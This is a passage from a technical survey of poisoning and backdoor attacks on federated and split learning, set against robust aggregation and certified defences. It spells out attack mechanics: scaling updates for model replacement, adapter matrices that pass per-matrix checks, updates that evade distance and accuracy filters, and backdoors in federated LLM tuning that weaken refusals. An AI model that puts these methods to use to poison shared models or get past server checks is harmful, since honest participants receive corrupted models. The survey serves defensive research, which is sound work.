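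Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of updates can withstand even one malicious client. Suppose $n$ clients send updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and the server computes

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i ,$$

where none of the weights $\lambda_i$ is zero. In a plain average, each weight is $1/n$. Let $U$ be any update that client $n$ would like the server to end up with. The client sends

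$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right).$$

The server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other clients' terms. Those terms cancel, which leaves $F = U$.

In the earlier example, three clients sent 1, 2 and 3, and the average was 2. If the third client wants an average of −10, it sends −33, because (1 + 2 − 33)/3 = −10. If the server gave that client a tenth of the weight, the client could still get −10 by sending a number further from zero. A weight of zero would stop it, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to know which client is malicious.

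The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other clients' updates before sending its own. In federated averaging, a client can work out only the sum of those updates, and only after the round ends. So the proof shows that averaging guarantees nothing in the worst case, but not that an ordinary client could carry out the attack.

### When the honest updates cancel

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that the attacker can often do without this knowledge. Let $w_t$ be the current global model and $X$ the model that the attacker wants to put in its place. If the server averages $m$ equally weighted updates, the attacker needs

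$$X = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{i \neq a} \Delta_i\Big),$$

where $\Delta_a$ is its own update. Solving for that update gives

$$\Delta_a = m\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{i \neq a} \Delta_i \;\approx\; m\,(X - w_t).$$

The approximation holds when the honest updates add up to nearly zero. This tends to happen late in training, when the model has learned the patterns that all clients share. Each update then reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, which differ from client to client, so the updates largely cancel. The attacker can then ignore the other clients and multiply the change it wants by $m$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

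In an example with ten clients, the model has one parameter, currently at 0.50. Nine honest clients train and return values near 0.50. The attacker wants the parameter to be 0.90, a change of 0.40, so it multiplies 0.40 by ten, adds the result to 0.50, and submits 4.50. The average is then about (9 × 0.50 + 4.50)/10 = 0.90.

If the honest clients return 0.52 on average, the result is 0.918, which is close enough to the attacker's target for most purposes. Earlier in training, they might still be moving the parameter to 0.70, and the same submission would produce 1.08. In a real network the attacker does this for millions of parameters at once, so the errors from attacking early can add up to a model that doesn't behave as planned.

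The attacker prepares the replacement model $X$ by training the current model on a mix of ordinary and backdoor examples, so that it learns the backdoor but still performs its normal task. Adding more clients per round does not dilute the attack, because the attacker can scale up its update to match. Averaging over thousands of phones defeated the GAN attack of 2017, but it does not stop model replacement unless the server also limits the size of updates.

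### Cars that become birds

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks:

| | Images | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 | Reddit posts from one month |
| Clients in total | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 100 |
| Model size | 2.7 million parameters | 10 million parameters |
| Backdoor | Cars with a certain feature count as birds | A chosen word completes a certain sentence |

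The features were green paint, racing stripes and a vertically striped wall behind the car. One of the backdoors made the word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

In the main test, the server selected one malicious client in one round. Accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100%, then declined gradually over the next 95 rounds. Accuracy on the ordinary task did not suffer. When the attacker only trained on backdoor examples and sent the update without scaling it, a single round had no lasting effect on the model. With scaling, the model also learned ten sentences at once, each with at least 90% accuracy, while its accuracy on the ordinary task fell by less than 1%.

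How long a backdoor lasted depended on the honest clients' data and on when the attacker planted it. The backdoor for the striped wall outlasted the one for green cars, probably because the honest clients' pictures had less in common with the striped wall. Among the sentences, "like driving Jeep" was one of the weakest, since "like driving" is a common phrase that honest clients' training overwrites, but even this backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the first rounds soon stopped working, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

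The image results probably overstate how durable such backdoors are. The server in that experiment moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the clients' average in each round, so honest clients needed longer to overwrite a backdoor. The researchers also gave the attacker all the pictures with the backdoor feature and measured success on rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs. The word-prediction experiment is more convincing because its server applied nearly the full average.

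A lone attacker may have to wait many rounds to be selected. If each round selects 100 of 83,293 clients, a given client takes part about once in 830 rounds. Eight malicious clients, or 0.01% of the total, can together expect to be selected about once in 100 rounds, and this was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over that period. A malicious hospital that joins every round doesn't have to wait and can renew a backdoor whenever it fades.

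### A single attacker in every round

Model replacement works best on a nearly finished model. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied a single malicious client that attacks from the start. The attacker wants the model to misclassify a particular input, such as by labeling one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. It trains on that picture with the false label and multiplies the resulting update by the number of clients.

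With ten clients training on Fashion-MNIST, the global model was highly confident in the wrong answer after three rounds, and it still became accurate on other pictures. Unless the attacker multiplied its update, the global model classified the sandal correctly even when the attacker's training data held 1,000 mislabelled copies of it, because averaging shrank the attacker's contribution to a tenth. In central training, Tramèr and colleagues had needed only a handful of mislabelled copies to change how a model treated one picture.

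Bhagoji and colleagues also came closer to the situation in Blanchard's proof. Their attacker estimates the other clients' next updates by subtracting its own share from the last change in the global model, as in the privacy attacks, and assuming that the others will do roughly the same again. Using this estimate raised the model's confidence in the false label from 0.63 to 0.82 in the second round of measurements and from 0.93 to 0.98 in the third. The gain was largest in the early rounds, when honest updates do not yet cancel each other out.

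A server that sees individual updates could test each one before accepting it. Bhagoji and colleagues considered checking whether an update makes the model less accurate on test data and whether it lies unusually far from the other updates. The simple attack failed the accuracy check in every round. When the attacker also trained the update to be accurate on ordinary data and close to the previous average of honest updates, it passed in 10 of 15 rounds. A refined version passed both checks in almost all rounds.

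This caution weakened the attack on a second dataset, where the model uses US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The simple attack reduced the model's accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%. The refined attack kept accuracy at 84%, but the model's confidence in the false answer was only about 0.7.

The two groups criticised each other's attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that Bhagoji's attacker must take part in every round, because the model otherwise forgets the false label. An experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues partly supports this. With 100 clients, ten per round, the misclassification was absent after some rounds with only honest clients, although it was present at the end of training. In the paper that drew this objection, Bhagoji and colleagues had called model replacement ineffective before the model converges. That is too strong, because early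 backdoors did enter the word predictor, though they were short-lived. A phone that the server might select only once would do better with model replacement late in training, while a member of a small consortium could use either attack.

Researchers still disagree about how realistic the threat is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic because it requires a stronger attacker, and notes that a backdoor from a single client may vanish as training continues. By contrast, *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as the main threat its defence must meet. The first view is reasonable for a federation that limits the size of updates and trains for many rounds after the attack. It is less reassuring for one that uses plain averaging, since the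 attacker might be selected shortly before the server releases the model.

### Who gets the corrupted model

The honest clients bear the damage because they receive the altered model and use it to make decisions, even though they contributed good data. The attacker can keep a clean copy of the model from an earlier round.

Many backdoors work without any further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a car's road-sign recogniser that mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Every car that runs the backdoored model misreads the advertisement wherever it appears, whereas someone disguising physical objects would have to alter hundreds of billboards to get the same result. In a phone keyboard, an ordinary user sets off the backdoor by happening to type the right words, and the attacker's suggestion might favour a brand or a political opinion.

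An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor because the trigger is rare. CIFAR-10 contains 30 pictures of green cars. Even if all of them were among the 10,000 test images, classifying every one as a bird would lower accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. A server or client could find the backdoor by testing green cars separately, but its operator would have to think of doing so. Nakada and colleagues consider backdoors a more serious threat than attacks on overall accuracy because a general drop in accuracy is easy to see, and the server can retrain the model.

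Honest clients also can't easily discover a backdoor from their own data. If they had many examples of the trigger, their training would tend to overwrite the backdoor, so the backdoors that last longest often use triggers that no honest client has examples of.

Tools that show which parts of an image influenced a model's decision may not help detect a poisoned model either. Bhagoji and colleagues applied several of them to a clean model and a poisoned one, and the resulting pictures were almost indistinguishable.

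### Language models and adapters

By 2026, much of this research had moved to language models. Clients that tune a large model together often use LoRA, where the small trainable addition to each original parameter matrix $W$ is the product of two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W' = W + AB .$$

Together these small matrices form an adapter. For one Llama model with 6.7 billion parameters, an adapter may have about 17 million parameters. Clients send only the adapters, so an attacker can manipulate far fewer numbers, but this does not prevent backdoors.

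In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five known backdoor methods with ten clients tuning three language models over 20 rounds. In one scenario, the attackers wanted the model to give negative replies whenever a prompt contained a trigger. With plain averaging, the Llama model gave negative replies to 44% to 92% of prompts with the trigger, depending on the method, and to at most 3% of prompts without it. The Mistral model was harder to corrupt, giving negative replies to 7% to 38% of prompts with the trigger. FLAME and FreqFed, two existing filters for suspicious updates, made little difference on Llama. FLAME caught only 16% of the malicious updates on average and flagged about half of the honest ones.

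These experiments are weaker evidence about a single attacker, because up to four of the ten clients were malicious. Chen and colleagues' own defence looks for updates that are too similar to each other, and a lone attacker's update has no other malicious update to match.

The backdoors look less well hidden in two other results than in the figures for negative replies. When the attackers tried to make Llama answer harmful questions, it did so for 43% to 57% of prompts with the trigger, but also for 40% to 47% without it. The attack had weakened the model's refusals in general, which a routine safety test could reveal. The tuned models also did very badly at their normal task. Under plain averaging, the average perplexity was about 256,000, and the replies shared almost no wording with the reference answers. A few extreme outputs can inflate an average perplexity, but the server's operator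 would be unlikely to release such a model without investigating.

Adapters also create a gap in the server's checks. In some systems, the server examines and averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, then multiplies the two averages. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that two matrices can each look normal while their product is harmful.

Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers and the server accepts anything between 0.8 and 1.2 for either. Honest clients who send a high value for one tend to send a low value for the other, so their products stay close to 1. An attacker sends 1.2 for both. The server accepts both numbers, but their product is 1.44. If nine honest clients average 1.0 for both numbers, the server's averages are each 1.02 and their product is about 1.04. This shift is small, but in real matrices many of them can add up across entries,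 layers and rounds.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients, two of them malicious and working independently. The share of openly malicious replies rose from 1.4% to 6.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.3% to 5.6% for ChatGLM, a Chinese model. For the largest Llama model, which has 33 billion parameters, the share rose only from 3.1% to 5.1%. Three detection methods found at most 1.2% of the malicious updates. However, ChatGLM's perplexity rose from 21 to 70, so a server that monitored the quality of its text could have noticed a problem.

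They argue that one malicious client is enough, although their standard test used two. If the server checks nothing, the claim follows from Blanchard's proof. The averages of the $A$ and $B$ matrices are both weighted sums, so a client that knows or can estimate the other contributions can choose both averages, and therefore their product. It remains uncertain how much a lone client can achieve while staying within the limits that a server sets for each matrix.

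The server could check the product as well, though this would sacrifice some of the efficiency that makes adapters attractive. This would close the gap that Dong and colleagues found, but it may not be enough. In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the server inspects the product as the update. The attacker imitates the statistical patterns of honest updates and evades checks on distance and direction, while reducing the global model's accuracy by up to 26%. To learn those patterns, the attacker must see some of the honest clients' individual updates, which an ordinary client of an honest server does not receive. The attack also targets overall accuracy rather than planting a hidden trigger, so the server would see the damage in its test scores even if it could not tell who had caused it.

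## Robust aggregation and its limits against one malicious client

Model replacement works because nothing limits how far one client can pull an average. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. These rules easily stop the crude attack described earlier. They work less well against an attacker who stays within the range of honest updates, and they can exclude honest clients whose data are unusual.

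### Four rules against one submission

In the earlier example, ten clients train a model with one parameter, currently at 0.50, and the attacker submits 4.50 to move the average to 0.90. Suppose the nine honest clients return 0.46, 0.47 and so on up to 0.54.

Norm clipping limits the length of each update. If an update $\Delta$ is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the server multiplies it by $\tau / \lVert \Delta \rVert$, which keeps its direction, and then averages as usual. With a threshold of 0.10, the attacker's change of 4.00 shrinks to 0.10 and moves the average by 0.01. The attacker would need 40 rounds to shift the parameter by 0.40, even if honest updates did not counteract the shift. If every honest client's training ended at 0.50 each round, the parameter would settle near 0.511, where nine honest changes of about 0.011 each cancel the attacker's change of 0.10. Honest updates may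 not counteract a backdoor if no honest client has examples of the trigger.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, or the mean of the middle two. Here it gives 0.505. The attacker would get the same result by sending 4,500, and could lower the median only to 0.495 by sending a large negative number.

A trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server expects. With $f = 1$, it discards 4.50 and 0.46 and also gives 0.505.

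Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed alongside their proof that averaging fails, compares whole updates and keeps only one:

1. For each update $V_i$, the server finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

With ten clients and $f = 1$, Krum scores each update against its seven nearest neighbours. The attacker's update scores about 111, while the updates 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 tie for the lowest score at 0.0044. Krum breaks the tie by client number. The Multi-Krum variant repeats the selection and averages several updates.

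Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, so it needs at least five clients to withstand one attacker. Under this condition, the neighbours used to score any update include at least one from an honest client, so malicious clients can't get an update selected just by keeping theirs close together. A simpler rule, which picks the update closest to *all* the others, withstands one malicious client but fails against two. One sends an extreme update to shift the centre of the group, and the other submits the shifted centre.

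The proof for Krum also assumes that honest updates are independent, fairly accurate random estimates of the same gradient. For ten clients and one attacker, the typical error of an honest update must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as training converges, but the error from using small batches may not, so the guarantee may lapse late in training, when model replacement works best.

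A careful attacker would not send 4.50 anyway. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes attacks that add a small bias in the same direction every round. No single update looks suspicious, but the errors accumulate and can eventually ruin the model.

### When an honest client is the outlier

Rules that discard outliers rely on honest clients sending similar updates. Suppose all nine clients are honest, and five send +1 while four send −1. The average is 0.11, but the median and Krum both return +1, so the four clients that sent −1 have no influence on the result.

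Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits. In the first test, 20 honest clients trained on a dataset where some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, five of 25 clients were malicious and all copied the updates of one honest client. The table shows the model's accuracy:

| Rule | No attacker, similar data | No attacker, differing data | Five copycats, differing data |
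|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

When the clients' data differed, the median and Krum did worse than a plain average in both tests. Centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from an initial guess at the average, did about as well as averaging because it shrinks unusual updates without discarding them.

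No filter can detect the copycats by their updates, because each one copies an honest client's update. But a lone client would struggle to use this attack, because it doesn't normally see other clients' individual updates, and a single copy would only double one client's weight.

Filtering can harm an honest client whose data is unusual. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models that stayed below 90% had learned only the two or three most common digits. Suppose the tenth client in the earlier example is an honest hospital with unusual patients, and its training gives 1.50. Averaging would move the parameter to 0.60 and clipping would move it to 0.51, but the median would stay at 0.505. The hospital has done the training and shown the server its update, but it gets back a model that has learned almost nothing from its patients. The other hospitals are also worse off, because the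 model will fail when they see a similar patient.

Krum selects one client's update each round, so the other clients have no influence on the global model in that round. The global model also reveals the selected update, which can make that client's data easier to reconstruct.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server randomly divides the updates into small buckets, averages each bucket, and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble each other more than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to reject an honest minority. However, one malicious update can corrupt the average of its whole bucket. With ten clients in buckets of two, one attacker controls one of five inputs instead of one of ten. With buckets of three, only four inputs remain, too few for Krum to withstand even one attacker.

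*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random buckets can fail to reduce the differences in some rounds, and that those rounds give an attacker its best opportunity. It reports a consistently smaller error from averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead.

### The error that no rule can remove

Better rules can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that a training algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

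$$\frac{n}{f} > 2 + B^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \varepsilon \ge \frac{G^2}{8\mu} \times \frac{1}{n/f - 2 - B^2} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the honest clients' average loss and the lowest value it could reach, and $\mu$ measures how sharply that loss curves around its minimum. $G$ sets how much the honest clients' gradients can differ even at the best model, and $B$ sets how much more they can differ when the average gradient is large.

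If one client is an attacker and $B = 0$, the last fraction is 1/3 with five clients, 1/8 with ten, and 1/998 with a thousand. A single attacker can therefore force a much larger error on a small consortium than on a large federation if the clients' data differ equally in both. When $B^2$ is 8 or more, one attacker in ten already violates the first condition, and no algorithm can guarantee anything.

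The proof compares two situations in which the server receives the same messages. In both, one client's updates pull the model in a different direction from most of the others'. In the first situation, this client is honest but has unusual data, and one of the others is malicious. In the second, this client is the attacker. The server has to produce the same model in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. The error grows with the distance between the clients' preferred models.

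The theorem describes the worst case for simple, bowl-shaped losses, so an attack on a neural network may do less harm. But the reason behind it applies to any aggregation rule that uses only the clients' updates. To do better, the server needs other information, such as trusted test data or knowledge of which hospital has unusual patients.

### One person with many clients

The number $f$ refers to clients, not people, so one attacker can count as several by registering extra accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. If the attacker in the example registers one extra account and submits 4.50 from both, a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end still includes one 4.50 and moves the parameter to about 0.95. With ten accounts against nine honest clients, the attacker has a majority and the median becomes 4.50.

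The server could plan for a larger $f$, but it would then discard more honest updates. With ten clients, Krum can't allow for more than three attackers. FoolsGold instead treats clients as attackers if their updates are too similar. But honest clients with similar data also send similar updates, and *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that this method greatly reduces accuracy.

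Many defences rely on someone else to keep out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks them, and argue that an operator facing millions of them should improve its identity checks before deploying federated learning. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), which screens updates to language models, treats both fake identities and clients that reset their identifier as out of scope. This division of work is reasonable, but it makes the protection from a robust rule depend on the registration process. A consortium of hospitals can check its members by hand, but a phone app that anyone can install needs some proof that each client is a separate, genuine device.

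### Letting groups of clients vote

Limiting the attacker's effect on the parameters doesn't guarantee that the model will classify a particular picture correctly, since a small change can plant a backdoor. Certified defences give a guarantee about the predicted class by training several models on different groups of clients and taking a vote among their predictions.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train each model on a random selection of $k$ out of $n$ clients. With ten clients and $k = 2$, there are 45 possible pairs, and one malicious client belongs to nine of them. If 33 models vote for the right label and 12 for the runner-up, the attacker can turn at most nine votes. The result is then 24 to 21, and the right label still wins. In general, $m$ malicious clients cannot change the winner if

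$$p_y - p_z \;>\; 2\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right),$$

where $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the shares of the vote for the winner and the runner-up without an attack. The expression in brackets is the share of models with at least one malicious client. The factor of two is there because each changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to its rival.

Training a model on every possible group of clients is usually impossible, since there are 17 trillion ways to choose ten clients from a hundred. Cao and colleagues train a random sample of these models and accept a small chance that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 clients and 500 models trained on ten clients each, they certified 88% of the MNIST test digits against any attack by 20 malicious clients. Those 20 clients could control about 18% of the models, so the winning label needed a lead of about 37 percentage points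 in the models' vote.

If each client belongs to only one group, the calculation is simpler and the server trains fewer models. Suppose 20 groups vote on a picture of a 3, and some mistake it for an 8:

| Malicious clients, each in a different group | Votes for 3 | Votes for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 7 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 11 |

One client can change only one vote, however extreme its update is. The picture is safe against three attackers if ties go to the lower digit, the rule Nakada and colleagues use in CARVY-FL.

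CARVY-FL improves how the groups are formed. When clients have different data, random grouping can produce groups that have no examples of some classes and therefore vote badly. CARVY-FL collects one initial training update from every client, uses these updates to estimate which clients have similar data, and spreads similar clients across different groups. In one test, each of 100 clients had 50 images of only two digits. CARVY-FL guaranteed correct answers for more than 80% of test images with up to five malicious clients, compared with up to two for random grouping.

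Nakada and colleagues also report that the guaranteed accuracy of a single global model falls to almost zero with one malicious client. This follows from the definition, which assumes that an attacker fully controls any model it helps to train. Their actual backdoor attacks are better evidence, since one to three malicious clients were enough for the backdoor to succeed almost every time against the single model.

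Voting has its own drawbacks. Each model learns from far fewer clients, which is a serious problem for a consortium of five. If clients receive their group's intermediate models, each sees a mixture of perhaps five updates instead of a hundred, which makes the privacy attacks in earlier sections easier. In CARVY-FL, a malicious client can also influence which group it is placed in by manipulating its initial update. The vote's margin varies by input, so an attacker who can choose the target input may pick one where the vote is close.

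### Millions of phones and a handful of hospitals

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that many of these defenses are unnecessary in practice. Researchers studying attacks that reduce overall accuracy typically assume that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. For Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to control at most 0.01% of clients if they manipulate updates, and at most 0.1% if they only manipulate training data.

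Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 devices. Buying them at an estimated $25 each would cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into the software, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app, and someone able to do all this could make more money by stealing passwords.

In simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, norm clipping kept accuracy within one percentage point of its original level in most tests, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Trimmed means and Multi-Krum did about equally well but need more computation. Clipping takes one pass over each update, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which is slow when a round has thousands of clients. With 0.1% of clients malicious over 5,000 rounds, accuracy under clipping fell by less than five points.

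The case for clipping is good, but the paper's claim that even plain averaging is "highly robust" is much weaker. The introduction reports that accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients sent crafted updates, but the results section reports a loss of about two points. The researchers also score each attack by the model's best accuracy in any round. Their attack on plain averaging sends an update so large that all learning stops once the server selects one malicious client, yet a model that did well before then still counts as robust. An operator could restore the earlier version, but would then have to keep the attacker out of every later round.

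The study also leaves out backdoors, though its appendix acknowledges that simple mislabelling can plant one despite state-of-the-art defences. A single malicious client exceeds the 0.01% limit in any federation with fewer than 10,000 members.

That last point matters most for institutions. One dishonest hospital in a group of five is 20% of the clients, 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic among phones. They argue that manipulated updates are unlikely in such groups because members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. An attacker would have to break into a bank's or hospital's systems and keep that access, or several members would have to collude.

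This describes an outsider well, but a member that wants to cheat already controls its own training software, so it needs neither an accomplice nor a break-in. Contracts can deter it only if the other members can later prove what it did, which is hard if nobody notices the backdoor and harder if the server kept no record of individual updates. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also takes a single adversary among organisations seriously.

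For training among institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks in which users, such as a bank's customers, supply false data. The false data was spread across up to 50 institutions or concentrated in a few, and it had no effect even on plain averaging. This suggests that a few dishonest customers pose little threat, but it provides little evidence about the harm a dishonest bank could do.

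Both positions rest on simulations and estimates of cost, not on records of attacks against deployed systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets because real federated data are proprietary. Their argument supports clipping as a default that needs little computation for large federations, but it doesn't show that a small consortium can do without stronger checks.

### Tests on images and language models in 2026

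Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, compared robust rules on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The clients had different mixes of classes. The table shows the results against a backdoor planted by model replacement:

| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.8% | 94.9% |
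| Trimmed mean | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| Krum | 51.6% | 6.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 1.5% |
| FedCRF, with test data on the server | 83.4% | 2.5% |

The median and trimmed mean kept the model accurate but did not stop the backdoor, although they had stopped the attack completely in the example with one parameter. When honest values are spread widely, four attackers pushing in the same direction can shift the median within that spread, and honest clients may have no data that would counteract the shift. Krum stopped the backdoor but also ruined the model's accuracy.

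Multi-Krum works well against some attacks, but its accuracy fell to 65.5% against attackers who stayed close to the average update. FedCRF, the researchers' own method, kept 83.6% by testing each client's model on ten examples per class and giving less weight to models that did badly or disagreed with the others. An older method that also tests clients on the server's data did equally well. These results support giving the server some trusted data, though Kirilenko and colleagues found that some backdoors still got through on a dataset of handwritten characters.

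For language models, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, had ten clients tune a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using LoRA. Three clients trained on harmful conversations. The researchers then gave the model harmful requests and used pattern matching to count safe replies:

| Server's method | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| Averaging, no malicious clients | 90.8% |
| Averaging | 51.7% |
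| Trimmed mean | 51.5% |
| FLAME | 52.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% |
| Trained detector, three versions | 84.4% to 91.9% |

With a different set of ordinary conversations, Multi-Krum did slightly worse than averaging. The attack did not reduce the model's score for general usefulness, so a server that checked only usefulness would have missed it.

The test put the older rules at a disadvantage because the server selected only three clients per round. With three clients, Krum's guarantee holds only if none are malicious, and in about 18% of rounds the attackers would have been in the majority. Tao and colleagues' smallest attack used two malicious clients out of ten, so the experiment doesn't show what a single malicious client could do. But a consortium could plausibly use rounds this small, and the older rules would offer it little protection.

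The detector is a simple classifier that the researchers trained beforehand on updates labelled harmless or harmful. It learned from the same kinds of harmful data that the attackers used, and it may need retraining for each new language model. The version that did best in this test has a more basic weakness, because it relies on a second adapter that each client trains and the server uses only for detection. The attackers in the experiment trained both adapters on harmful data, but a malicious client could train the second one on harmless conversations and pass the check.

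FedLNS avoids this weakness by examining the model the client submits. The server looks at the normalisation layers, small parts of the network that rescale the values passing through it, and compares their changes with those from other clients in past rounds. If the clients in a round fall into two distinct groups, the server discards the group that deviates more. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 clients, up to 40% of whom trained on wrong words. At 40%, its models predicted text better than those from six other defences, with perplexity up to 18.6% lower.

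Those attackers did not try to hide, and Li and colleagues' threat model excludes clients that deliberately imitate honest changes in the normalisation layers. A malicious client that knows the rule could try training to imitate those changes, much as the attacker of Bhagoji and colleagues learned to pass the server's accuracy and distance checks.

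## Attacks when the model is cut into parts held by different parties

Robust rules compare updates that clients computed in the same round from the same global model. Split learning produces no such set of updates, because clients take turns and each runs only a few layers of the network, while a server runs the rest. This division lets a phone or a small clinic help train a network too large for its own hardware.

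### How one client's training reaches the next

In the "U-shaped" version of split learning, the client runs the first layers $f$ and the last layers $h$, and the server runs the layers $s$ in between. The model's output for an input $x$ is $h(s(f(x)))$. One training step goes as follows:

1. The client runs a batch of its data through $f$ and sends the intermediate values to the server.
2. The server runs these values through $s$ and sends back the result.
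3. The client runs the result through $h$ and uses its labels to compute the loss.
4. The client updates $h$ and sends the server the gradient with respect to the values it received.
5. The server updates $s$ and sends back the gradient with respect to the values *it* received, which the client uses to update $f$.

When its turn ends, the client hands $f$ and $h$ to the next client, which continues training them. In a simpler version, the server also runs the last layers, but clients then have to send it their labels.

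A malicious client can affect the others through the layers it hands over and through the gradients it sends, which change the server's layers. Neither is averaged with other clients' contributions, so the malicious client's changes enter the model in full, as they did in the turn-taking system that the 2017 GAN attack targeted.

### Imitating another client's images

*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed that a malicious client can carry out the GAN attack in split learning, which some advocates of split learning had suggested it would prevent. The attack normally uses a frozen copy of the global model as its discriminator, but a client in split learning has no copy of the server's layers, so the malicious client uses the live model instead. It runs its generator's images through the model as if they were training data, labels them as the target class, and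 uses the returned gradient to improve the generator.

The server updates its layers at every step, so it would learn to classify the generator's poor early images as genuine members of the class. To prevent this, the attacker multiplies the gradient it sends by a tiny number $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the privacy budget) and divides the gradient it gets back by the same number.

Suppose the server's part is a single weight of 2 and the attacker's gradient is 0.5. The server would normally return 2 × 0.5 = 1. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the value used in the experiments, the attacker sends 0.000005, receives 0.00001 and scales it back up to 1. The generator gets the full gradient, but the server's weight moves only a hundred-thousandth as far as normal. In every other step, the attacker gives the generated images a false label and trains normally, which pushes honest clients to reveal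 more about the class, as in the original attack.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this with ten honest clients and one attacker on handwritten digits and the AT&T faces. After 10,000 training steps, the generator produced recognisable images of each of the three classes they targeted in each dataset. They present sample images as evidence but do not measure how closely these match the victims' own. Melis and colleagues' objection that such images show only what a class looks like therefore applies here too.

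Pasquini and colleagues say the attack works equally well when clients train in parallel and average their layers, but they tested only clients taking turns. Averaging over many clients weakened the original attack and might weaken this one. A server could also look for unusually small gradients. Pasquini and colleagues reply that a batch of easy examples also produces small gradients. But a gradient 100,000 times smaller than normal would mean the model was roughly 99.999% sure of every image in the batch, which would be suspicious early in training. A larger $\varepsilon$ would be harder to notice but would disturb the server's layers more.

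The paper is better known for a different attack, in which a malicious server steers the clients' first layers until it can reconstruct individual training images. A client cannot do this, because it doesn't receive the other clients' intermediate values.

### Rolling back a poisoned model

A malicious client can also plant a backdoor. If the third of ten clients does so, every client after it starts from a poisoned model. A server that waits until the end of the round to look for outliers would have to discard the work of seven honest clients along with the attacker's. Comparing the ten updates is also unreliable, because each client starts from a different model, so even two clients with identical data could produce different updates.

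In 2025, Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, in *SafeSplit*, proposed that the server check its own layers after every turn. Let $B_t$ be the server's parameters after turn $t$, and let $N$ be the number of clients. The server stores the last $N$ versions and computes for each

$$S_t = \text{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1}), \qquad E_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{closest}} \lVert S_t - S_i \rVert .$$

The server uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to express the change in the parameters as a sum of waves, and keeps only the lowest-frequency ones, which change most when a network learns something new. The score $E_t$ is the sum of the distances from this change to the $N/2 + 1$ most similar changes. A backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so planting one should take an unusually large change and produce a high score. A second score, based on the angles between stored versions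 of the model, measures how abruptly the parameters change direction.

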